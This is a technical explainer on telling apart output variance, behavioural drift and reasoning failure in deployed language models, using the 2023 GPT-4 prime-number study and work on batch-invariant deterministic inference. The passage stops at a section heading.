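# Output variance, behavioural drift and reasoning failure in deployed language models: how to tell them apart

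## What the three terms mean and how they differ

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use these models in chat windows, help desks and coding tools, and sell access to them through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send questions and receive answers. When one of these services disappoints users, they tend to make similar complaints, such as that it is unreliable, that it used to be better, or that it got the same thing right yesterday, but quite different problems can cause these complaints.

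*Output variance* is the difference between the answers that an unchanged service gives when asked the same question repeatedly. *Behavioural drift* is a change over calendar time in the answers that the same question tends to get. A *reasoning failure* is an invalid or missing step between the question and an answer that looks plausible and is sometimes correct. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, taking a majority vote over ten runs reduces variance but does not correct a mistake that all ten runs share.

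### How a service produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are pieces of a few letters up to a whole word. From all the text so far it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the version with a temperature T. If ℓ stands for a logit, the probability of token i is

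$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. Suppose a shop's refund assistant has written "We will refund you in" and only two next tokens are at all likely, "cash" with a logit of 2 and "credit" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Halving the temperature makes them 0.88 and 0.12, and doubling it makes them 0.62 and 0.38. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the largest logit. Some APIs return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1. For "cash" that is about −0.31.

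Each token the model samples changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so two answers can start with the same sentence and reach opposite conclusions.

Customers can sometimes set the temperature. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a range from 0 to 2 and a default of 1. Several newer models no longer allow the choice. An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a request for 0.2 failing because the model accepts only 1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also reject any value but the default. Customers of these models have to accept the variance or deal with it after the answers arrive. Even a temperature of 0 would not guarantee identical answers, because of how the hardware does arithmetic.

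Many current models also write out reasoning steps before they answer. The model samples these reasoning tokens in the same way as any others. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes models that produce them before the visible text, between parts of it, and between tool calls. Customers may never see them. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic provides readable summaries on request but never the raw text. Even visible steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, because a model can reach an answer one way and write out a different derivation. *Stated reasoning* is therefore a safer name for these steps.

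The *served system* is everything that produces an answer at a given time: the weights (the numbers that training produced), the hardware and numerical code, the sampling settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation), the tools, and the code that controls how much of a long conversation still reaches the model. A change to any of these can change the answers. Chauvin and colleagues give as examples further training, compression of the weights, edits to the system prompt, new versions of the numerical software and a different set of graphics processors. They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the model Grok on the platform X ran with a modified system prompt, which did not require any change to the weights. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A *pinned version*,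 a dated model name that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model, protects an operator only in part, because other parts of the served system can still change.

### The definitions in symbols

Let x be the input, meaning everything the user supplies, including the earlier turns of the conversation. Let z be the reasoning and y the answer. The served system at time t is then a probability distribution P_t(z, y | x). For a model that reasons first and answers afterwards, it splits into two factors:

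$$P_t(z,y\mid x)=P_t(z\mid x)\,P_t(y\mid x,z)$$

Adding up over all possible z gives P_t(y | x), the distribution of answers alone.

Output variance is the spread of P_t(y | x) while x and t stay fixed. One convenient measure is the chance that two runs disagree, which is 1 − Σ P_t(y | x)², with the sum over all answers y. This chance is zero when every run gives the same answer.

Behavioural drift means that P_t(y | x) and P_t′(y | x) differ for the same x at two dates t and t′. Chauvin and colleagues use nearly the same definition, counting two services, or one service on two dates, as equivalent only if their answers have the same distribution for every prompt. They do not separate the causes of a difference because, they argue, a systematic change can break an application whatever its origin. An operator can establish drift without knowing its cause, though they will eventually want to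 know it. One answer from March and a different one from June do not establish drift, because two draws from an unchanged distribution can also differ.

A reasoning failure occurs in a single pair (z, y) when the reasoning z contains an invalid step or lacks a necessary one, but the answer y is still plausible. Judging which steps are valid requires a standard outside the probabilities, such as the rules of arithmetic or the text of a refund policy. The rate of reasoning failure for a question is the total probability of all the pairs that are faulty by that standard.

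All of this depends on what counts as the same answer. If y is the exact wording, changing a comma produces a different answer, but if y is the decision (cash or credit, yes or no), most rewordings count as the same answer. Anyone reporting variance or drift has to say which definition of y they are using.

### One question, forty runs

A fictional shop accepts returns of opened goods within 30 days of delivery and unopened goods within 60, and its assistant may offer either cash or store credit. A tester sends the assistant the same message 20 times in one hour in March, each time in a fresh conversation, and 20 times again in June: "My lamp arrived 24 days ago. I opened the box and don't like it. Can I return it?" The assistant correctly accepts the return all 40 times. The rest of the record is below.

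| Date | Offers cash | Offers store credit | Steps apply the 60-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 20 runs | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| June, 20 runs | 5 | 15 | 4 |

The variance shows within each row. In March, 14 customers asking the same question would have received cash and 6 would have received store credit, and the chance that two runs give different answers is about 0.42. No answer breaks the policy, though customers who compare their answers may still feel badly treated.

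Drift appears as a difference between the rows. Cash was the more common offer and is now the rarer one, perhaps because somebody added a line about store credit to the system prompt in May. If the served system had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. The variance has hardly changed, with the chance of disagreement in June at about 0.38, so an operator who tracked only variance would have missed the drift.

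The last column shows the reasoning failures. In four runs on each date, the steps apply the limit for unopened goods to a lamp the customer has opened. The answer is still correct because 24 is less than both 30 and 60, so reading only the answers will not reveal the fault, and neither will repeating the question in July.

A tester can detect variance by repeating the question now with everything else unchanged, and drift by repeating it later and comparing the two batches. To find a reasoning failure, the tester has to examine the steps and then change something, most simply the question. For example, the tester can change the question so that the lamp arrived 45 days ago, which makes the correct answer no. If about four runs in twenty now accept the return, the wrong limit is affecting the answer. If none does, even where the steps still cite 60 days, the written steps don't produce the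 answer. If all twenty accept it, including runs whose steps cite the correct 30 days, the assistant is ignoring the limit. On a model whose weights are public, the tester can also edit z directly and let the model continue from the altered steps.

Providers often send successive requests to different processors, so the probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues treat this variation as random noise within a single distribution. Its effects count as variance as long as the mix of processors stays the same. If the provider changes that mix by moving traffic to other hardware, any resulting change in the answers is drift. OpenAI's reference page has listed a separate feature for each. The `seed` parameter, now deprecated, makes a best effort at repeatable sampling without guaranteeing it, and the `system_fingerprint` in the response lets customers watch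 for changes in the backend.

The three are separate properties, so a service can have any combination of them. If all forty runs had offered cash and applied the 60-day limit, the service would have had a reasoning failure on every run but no variance or drift. If the first twenty runs had all offered cash and the last twenty had all offered credit, with sound reasoning throughout, it would have had only drift.

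One can also cause another. If an assistant picks the wrong limit in a fifth of its runs on the 45-day question, twenty runs will give roughly sixteen refusals and four acceptances, so the reasoning failure shows up as variance. If an update then raises the error rate to three fifths, the same fault also shows up as drift. Such a record shows all three, and the faulty step is the place to start the repair.

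### Other meanings of "drift"

Researchers use the word "drift" for at least four other things, so some of the papers an operator is likely to find describe a different problem.

The oldest use of "drift" comes from classical machine learning, where it describes a change in the world around a fixed model. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, defines concept drift as a change over time in P_t(X, y), the joint distribution of inputs and their correct labels. That distribution is the product of P_t(X), the distribution of inputs, and P_t(y | X), the distribution of correct labels for a given input. Here y is the correct answer, not the answer the system gives. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) restates the idea as a statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. In the shop, P_t(X) changes when many customers ask about unwanted gifts in January, and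 P_t(y | X) changes when the owner cuts the limit for opened goods to 14 days. Either change can make the assistant perform worse even if nobody has altered it. Replaying the March questions in June distinguishes concept drift from behavioural drift. If the answers have the same distribution as before, the change is in the assistant's surroundings rather than in the assistant.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, instead calls run-to-run variability "baseline behavioural drift" and reserves "behavioural drift" for progressive change over time. Nicholson sent the same prompts to two models 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero the result was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b; at 0.7 it was 0.99 for both. Thirty identical answers would score 0.03, so even 0.09 means two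 or three different texts per prompt. These figures are useful measures of variance, but "drift" is the wrong word for them because the repeated runs do not compare one date with another. The measure also counts every change of wording, so the decisions in those answers may have varied much less.

*When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) uses "drift" in a related sense, for answers that change when the prompt changes in form but not in meaning. This compares P_t(y | x) with P_t(y | x′), for two inputs on the same date.

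"Drift" can also mean decline within one long conversation, which is the use most easily confused with the calendar sense. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) studies "context drift", the gradual departure of a model's replies from the user's original goal over successive turns. It measured how far the token probabilities of three open models lay from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal generally narrowed it, although one of the two tasks ran for only eight turns. "Persona drift" is a related idea. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity and found that they moved away from their usual assistant character in conversations about therapy or philosophy but stayed within its range in conversations about coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested behaviour over long coding sessions and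 found a marked shift in 17 of 23 models. Both findings may be right, because the two studies measured different things over sessions of different lengths.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) extends the idea to groups of cooperating agents and reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in simulated workflows. Because the workflows were simulated, these figures illustrate a concern but don't provide a rate for real deployments.

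In the notation above, none of these within-conversation effects is behavioural drift. By turn fifty the input x contains forty-nine earlier turns, so it is a different input, and P_t can be exactly what it was at turn one. Starting a fresh conversation removes the accumulated history and any decline that depends on it, unless the service carries memories across, but the effects of a change in the weights or the system prompt remain. This is the main reason to reserve "behavioural drift" for change over calendar time. An operator whose product worked in March and stops working in June needs to know whether P_t has changed, and can find out with a single comparison that holds x fixed and varies t. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) uses the closest term, "version drift", and lists it separately from "multi-step reasoning drift". Neither that second term nor "Reasoning Drift" in *Agreeing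 on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) refers to change over calendar time. Beesetty's term covers an answer whose early steps are correct and whose later step introduces an error that spreads.

"Reasoning failure" also has a wider sense. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) applies the term to any response that departs significantly from logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness, and to unstable performance across small variations of a task. That definition suits a survey but is too broad for diagnosis, because it would include much of what this report calls variance, as well as plain wrong answers that anyone with an answer key can catch. The narrower sense covers the cases where checking the answer is not enough.

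The narrower sense requires somebody to judge the steps, and judges disagree about them. Beesetty had native speakers of eleven languages review 179 worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared their verdicts with those of an AI inspector. Agreement on whether the final answer was correct reached 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.09 on whether a wrong answer came from one particular fault, in which the solution mentions a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. People could recognise this fault reasonably well, since two sets of human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.66. When the same model received the humans' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so the inspector's original instructions largely explain the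 disagreement. Most of these solutions had wrong answers, so reviewers knew that something had gone wrong. A correct answer gives no such hint, so a tester looking for the misapplied 60-day limit should write down what counts as a fault, with an example, before reading the first transcript.

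## GPT-4 and the prime numbers: one result, three explanations

In the early summer of 2023, many users of OpenAI's ChatGPT were convinced that GPT-4, the strongest model behind it, had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, published what looked like a measurement of the decline. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported that the March version of GPT-4 had correctly identified 97.6% of a set of prime numbers and the June version only 2.4%.

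A fall that large could mean that GPT-4 had lost the ability to work out whether a number is prime, that it had never worked it out and now guessed differently, or that its answers varied so much that two batches differed by chance. The researchers published the models' answers with the paper, so others could check which explanation fitted.

### The study and its two versions

OpenAI offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through its API. Chen and colleagues sent both snapshots of each model the same questions, without adding a system prompt and at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so little randomness remains except where two tokens nearly tie.

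The first version of the paper covered four tasks: prime numbers, sensitive questions, writing code and visual puzzles. Each prime-number prompt asked whether a given number was prime and told the model to think step by step before answering Yes or No in square brackets. All 500 numbers were prime. They came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which compiled them to study how models defend a wrong answer. A model that wrongly says a prime is not prime has to invent factors to justify its answer, and anyone can check that they are false. That experiment needed only primes, but a test of whether a model can tell primes from other numbers needs both kinds.

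Chen, Zaharia and Zou changed the test within two weeks. The change log of their data release, *LLM Drifts* (2023), dates the first version to 18 July and records four new tasks and a more varied set of questions for an existing task on 1 August. The prime test in the revised paper keeps the original 500 primes and adds 500 composite numbers (numbers with a factor other than 1 and themselves), drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On these 1,000 questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

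### What a test made only of primes can measure

Before the revision, two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), replied to the first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that a model can do well on a set of primes without checking any of the numbers. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100%, and if an update makes it always answer "not prime", its score falls to 0% even though its ability to identify primes hasn't changed.

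Suppose a fraction p of the test numbers are prime, and a model answers correctly on a share s of the primes and a share c of the composites. Its accuracy is then

$$A = p\,s + (1-p)\,c$$

A test made up only of primes can't show whether a model recognises composites. If a model switches from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime", its accuracy on that test falls from 100% to 0%, which looks like a collapse. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, its accuracy stays at 50%, because either answer is right for half the numbers.

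Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do under some prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular one. Models acquire most of their capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat for an existing model. Companies regularly change how a model responds through fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behaviour to change often and capability to stay largely the same, and they found nothing in the first version that contradicted this.

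A lost capability is a much stronger claim than behavioural drift, because it means that no other wording of the question brings back the old performance. Chen and colleagues tried only two wordings of the prime question, with and without the request for steps, which is too few to support that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the evidence for a loss was missing, but they did not show that the capability survived.

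### What the revised data show

The first four rows below split the revised results by type of number. The last three are calculated for models that follow a fixed rule.

| Model | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
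| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Not prime" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

If a model's answers do not depend on the number it is given, its first two columns add up to 100%, whatever its default and even if it guesses at random. The total is 102% for GPT-4's June snapshot and 99% for GPT-3.5's March snapshot. Both were answering "not prime" to nearly everything, as Narayanan and Kapoor had suspected. But the total for GPT-4's March snapshot is 168%, so its answers did depend on the number. A flipped default therefore cannot fully explain the change in GPT-4, and the June snapshot did perform worse on this balanced set.

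Narayanan and Kapoor had nevertheless found all four snapshots "equally awful", with the March GPT-4 almost always answering "prime". The results probably differ because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used 500 products of two primes, in the same range as the original set, and excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that no model could succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, and about two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that answered "not prime" to those and "prime" to everything else would score about 84% on the revised test, as the March GPT-4 did.

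That match does not prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but it means that the 84% score is not evidence of anything more demanding. A model that recognised every multiple of 2, 3 and 5 would have got about 82% of the composites right, so the March snapshot, at 70.4%, must have missed some of those multiples.

The revised paper also reports a check of the March snapshot's working on eight randomly chosen numbers. It found GPT-4's logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic mistakes and seven correct conclusions. Five of the numbers were prime. Two of the composites, 16,450 and 9,175, can be ruled out from the last digit. The third, 4,323, is a multiple of 3, and GPT-4 called it prime. Looking only at the last digit would have given the same eight answers, so the check cannot distinguish careful division from a shortcut.

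The authors added a comparison that better supports their side. Asking the March GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score by 24.4 percentage points, from 59.6% to 84.0%, even if the steps mainly helped it notice easy factors. The June snapshot scored 51.0% without the request and 51.1% with it. A second task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short range, points the same way. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.) GPT-4 fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, when it mostly answered that there was exactly one. Since mostly giving that answer earned only 35.2%, a fixed answer is a poor explanation for the March score. When asked for steps, the March model did something useful that the June model no longer did under the same prompt.

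### Reading the steps

GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning. The average length of its answers to the prime questions fell from 638 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the drop. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the reasons for it were unclear, but the revised paper attributes it to a weaker tendency to follow instructions.

The model had little chance of working out whether a number was prime without writing out the steps. Zhang and colleagues argue, relying on standard conjectures in complexity theory, that above a certain size of number, the type of network behind these models cannot determine whether the number is prime in the single pass that produces one token. If they are right, a model that begins its reply with the answer has to guess or use a shortcut for numbers above that size. In this report's terms, the June snapshot's bare answers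 are reasoning failures because they omit every necessary step.

Longer answers can have the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a March answer about 19,997 in which GPT-4 lists the primes it has to try, states that none of them divides the number, and stops. They call this pretending to run the procedure. They would count printing the remainder for every prime as clear evidence of real work, but they acknowledge that intermediate cases are less clear, such as going through the primes one at a time and only asserting each result.

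The transcripts in the revised paper contain several faults of this kind, but most did not make the answer wrong. When asked whether 7,937 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 estimated its square root at about 89 and listed the primes up to 83. The root is slightly above 89, so a complete check has to include 89. The answer, "prime", was correct, but the same procedure would have given the wrong answer for 7,921, which is 89 × 89.

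The transcript for 4,323 looks more thorough, with 17 divisions written out, each followed by the words "with a remainder". Two of the 17 have no remainder, since 4,323 is exactly 3 × 1,441 and 11 × 393. GPT-4 wrote both quotients correctly but still added "with a remainder". The paper points out the first error.

GPT-3.5 gives the clearest example of a correct answer with a missing step. Its June snapshot tested 17,077 for divisibility by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, then stated that it had checked every prime up to the square root and correctly concluded that the number is prime. The square root is about 130.7, so the model had skipped 25 of the 31 primes it needed to check. It also got the test for 13 wrong, subtracting four times the last digit instead of adding it. For the same number, the March snapshot wrote "No" first, then gave an explanation that ended by calling 17,077 prime. The answer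 was scored as wrong, and the explanation cannot have produced it because it came afterwards.

An accuracy figure would not show any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor exposed the shortcut by changing the questions to composite numbers without small factors, much as a tester would change the lamp's delivery date from 24 days ago to 45. A later section covers explanations that do not match the real basis of an answer.

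### Variance and drift in the same answers

Chance cannot explain the main result, even though the paper gives no repeat runs for the prime questions. The percentages in the paper's first version correspond to 488 correct answers out of 500 in March and 12 in June. If both versions of GPT-4 had answered each question by coin toss, either total would rarely have fallen outside the range of roughly 225 to 275.

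The March GPT-4 got 70.4% of the composites right, but with only one run per number, we can't tell whether it would be right every time on about 70% of the numbers or about 70% of the time on each number. The difference matters to an operator because a majority vote over several runs would change nothing in the first case and help a great deal in the second.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* does report repeat runs for a test in which GPT-3.5 answered 1,506 opinion-poll questions. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of the model's answers changed. Running the March snapshot twice changed 2.8% of the answers, and running the June snapshot twice changed 7.0%. The repeat runs measure output variance, and 27% is well above both figures, so most of the change must come from the difference between the snapshots.

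The evidence for the primes is only anecdotal. The appendix includes another March answer about 19,997, longer than the one Narayanan and Kapoor quote, in which GPT-4 wrote out a quotient for each of the 33 odd primes up to 139. Five of the quotients are off by 0.2 or more, though none of the correct quotients is a whole number. Both runs ended in "prime", so the pair shows no variance if y is the final answer. But the stated reasoning changed from a bare assertion to a page of division at a temperature of 0.1.

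Whether the fall from March to June counts as behavioural drift depends on which model name a customer used. The study compared two snapshots that were available at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), applications that requested "gpt-4" would move to the June snapshot automatically on 27 June, so their operators would have seen drift without changing their code. Operators who requested the March snapshot by its dated name would have seen none, provided that OpenAI kept its promise not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. The study did not test that promise, which would have required sending the same questions to the same snapshot on two dates. A later section describes cheaper ways to do this.

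The study also could not establish whether ChatGPT users' complaints were justified, because its questions went through the API, and the chat product may have had different instructions and settings. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed he and his co-authors were not suggesting a deliberate downgrade to save money. On 20 July, two days after the paper appeared, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying that most of its metrics had improved but that performance might get worse on some tasks. It said this was why it lets API customers pin a version, and it extended support for the March snapshots by at least nine months.

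### The code that stopped running

The other large decline in the first version was on a programming test. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises and an automatic judge, and submitted each reply unedited. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June.

The cause was mostly formatting. The prompt asked for only the code, but the June snapshot added marks before and after the program that tell a chat window to display it as code. The judge tried to run these marks along with the program and reported an error. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test did not check whether the code itself was correct, so formatting meant to be helpful counted against the model.

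Other people could settle this without querying GPT-4 again, because the replies were public. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, reports a re-scoring in which the judge accepted 26 of the 50 March programs, 5 of the June programs as written, and 35 of the June programs once the extra text was removed. The revised paper reports the same results as 52%, 10% and 70%. A gain of nine problems in fifty is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become a better programmer and no evidence that its programming had collapsed.

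"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" still identified a real problem. A company that fed GPT-4's replies straight into another program would have found most of them failing in June, even though the code inside them was good. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write that a change of behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability. But the two need different repairs, and here a short script to strip the Markdown marks around the code would have been enough.

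This kind of scoring can also make an update look better than it is. The revised paper includes a question-answering agent built with the software framework LangChain, which accepts a model's reply only in a prescribed format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the paper's example, the March snapshot had found the correct answer, but LangChain could not read it and returned an error. Part of the improvement was therefore probably in formatting rather than knowledge. In another of the paper's tests, GPT-4's success at extracting an answer in a requested form fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June snapshot capitalised the word inside the brackets.

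### How to design the test

The easiest lesson to apply is to balance the items so that half the correct answers are Yes and half are No. The tester should report the two halves separately, because a single overall score can still hide a change in the model's default answer. Testers should control difficulty just as carefully. The revised prime test was balanced, but most of its composites could be recognised by their last digit. If it had included a separately scored group of composites with no factor below 30, one table would have shown what two research teams later found.

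Repeated runs need not mean more requests, since ten runs on each of 100 numbers use as many as one run on each of 1,000. The smaller sample of numbers makes the overall average less precise, but the tester learns how much the answers to each question vary and can compare that with the change between dates. Testing a few rewordings of the prompt also helps to separate behaviour from capability. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor named prompt sensitivity as one of the hard problems in evaluating language models, and said that GPT-4 now needed slightly different prompts to bring out what it could do.

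Format, answer and steps each need their own score. For a prime question, the tester would record whether the reply follows the requested format, gives the right answer in any format, and contains a valid check of every prime up to the number's square root. The June GPT-4 would have passed on format, answered correctly for nearly all the composites, and failed on steps almost everywhere. That pattern would have pointed immediately to the missing steps, whereas the headline figure of 2.4% made it seem that the model could no longer do the arithmetic.

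All of this requires keeping the full text of every reply, because the service may later be withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the shutdown of GPT-4's March snapshot to 26 March 2026 and schedules the June snapshot's for 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed the June snapshot among its upcoming shutdowns. Researchers can no longer rerun the comparison through the standard API, but they can still re-score the answers that Chen and colleagues saved.

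## The same prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

At temperature 0 a model always takes its most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

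All 1,000 answers begin with the same 102 tokens, which give Feynman's date of birth and end just before his birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continue with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". If y is the exact text, two runs disagree at least 92% of the time, because no single answer makes up more than 7.8% of the total. This first split doesn't change y if y is the city where Feynman was born, because Queens is part of New York City.

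The weights, settings and prompt stayed the same throughout, so the differences between runs are output variance. They can't come from sampling, because the model doesn't sample at temperature 0.

### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

To compute a logit, a model adds up thousands of products. Computers store these as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the total depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should cancel to exactly zero, added them up 10,000 times in random order, and got 102 different totals, all extremely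 close to zero.

A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will return the same outputs twice, even though its graphics processors (GPUs) divide the work among many cores running in parallel. The total of a floating-point sum can change with the order of addition, so people often attribute varying answers to cores finishing in a different order on each run. Some GPU operations do add results in whatever order the cores finish, but a language model normally uses none of them when it produces text. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices of floating-point numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, with the cores working in parallel, and got exactly the same result each time.

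But a user controls only one request in that set. Servers process many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, adapt to that size. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, most cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, the result for that row changed. Other users' words don't affect the answer, since only the shape of the batch matters.

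Usually the effect on the answer is nil, because the most probable token is well ahead of the next one. The effect appears where two tokens almost tie. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only eight binary digits, so that neighbouring values near 20 are 0.125 apart. If the token that starts "Queens" leads the token that starts "New" by less than the rounding error, a change in batch size can reverse them. From then on the two runs are continuing different texts, and each can meet near-ties of its own. Seven two-way splits in succession are enough for 128 different answers. (Near-ties also have a use, as detectors of silent changes to a service, which a later section describes.)

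Longer outputs give runs more chances to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different result. It also reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could alter the answers. Of the three, only the batch size changes from minute to minute in a served system that is otherwise unchanged, so its effect is variance.

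Load also follows a daily pattern. An operator who collects one set of answers at night and a later set at midday may mistake a difference in load for drift, so it is safer to spread both sets over the same hours.

### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

*Batch invariance* means that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that contain long sums: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration at every batch size, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

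Attention was harder, because its sums run over the whole text so far and a server has to split them to keep its cores busy. Ordinary kernels vary the number of parts with the load, so 1,000 entries might be split into four parts of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The lab fixed the size of each part instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 entries are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

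With these kernels switched on, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the lab had changed only the kernels. To measure the slowdown, the lab had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

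SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, adopted the method within weeks. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials of the same prompt gave as many as 18 different outputs in the ordinary mode, while the deterministic mode gave one in every test. The deterministic mode slowed inference by 24% to 55%, with an average of 34% for the two better attention kernels. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which fixes the random draws, so answers can repeat even at temperatures above 0. A seed alone would not make answers repeat reliably, because slightly different probabilities can turn the same draw into a different token. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

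### What operators can get in 2026

vLLM, the other leading open-source serving program, has a similar mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta in late 2026. At first vLLM supported it only on Nvidia's H100 generation and newer. It now also runs on older Nvidia processors and on some from AMD and Intel.

On larger models and realistic traffic, these modes slow serving more than the early figures suggested. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per output token for two models, each served on four H100s. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its standard mode, depending on the workload, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the highest ratios come from servers that could not keep up with their queues. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one request in a batch needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use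 the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. It suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

Researchers have since found faster methods. Many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and the batch affects the result only because the server uses it to choose which kernel to run. Xin and colleagues therefore fix that choice in advance for each kind of workload, which brings the median time per token to about 1.1 times the standard. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's latency, and *CoRun* (2026) pads batches for the same purpose. Operators who run their own servers and will install research software can now get repeatable text with roughly 10% more time.

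Customers of commercial APIs can't choose the kernels, and the controls they do have are disappearing. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs using the deprecated `seed` parameter as only "(mostly) deterministic". In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer points out that OpenAI's newer Responses API has no equivalent. Microsoft's *reproducible output*, which covers the same feature on Microsoft's cloud, says some variability is not uncommon even when the seed and the system fingerprint both match.

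According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting for any model. Customers have lost less than it may seem, because results were not fully deterministic even at 0, according to the temperature entry in Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for programmers.

### Sampling, rounding and rewording

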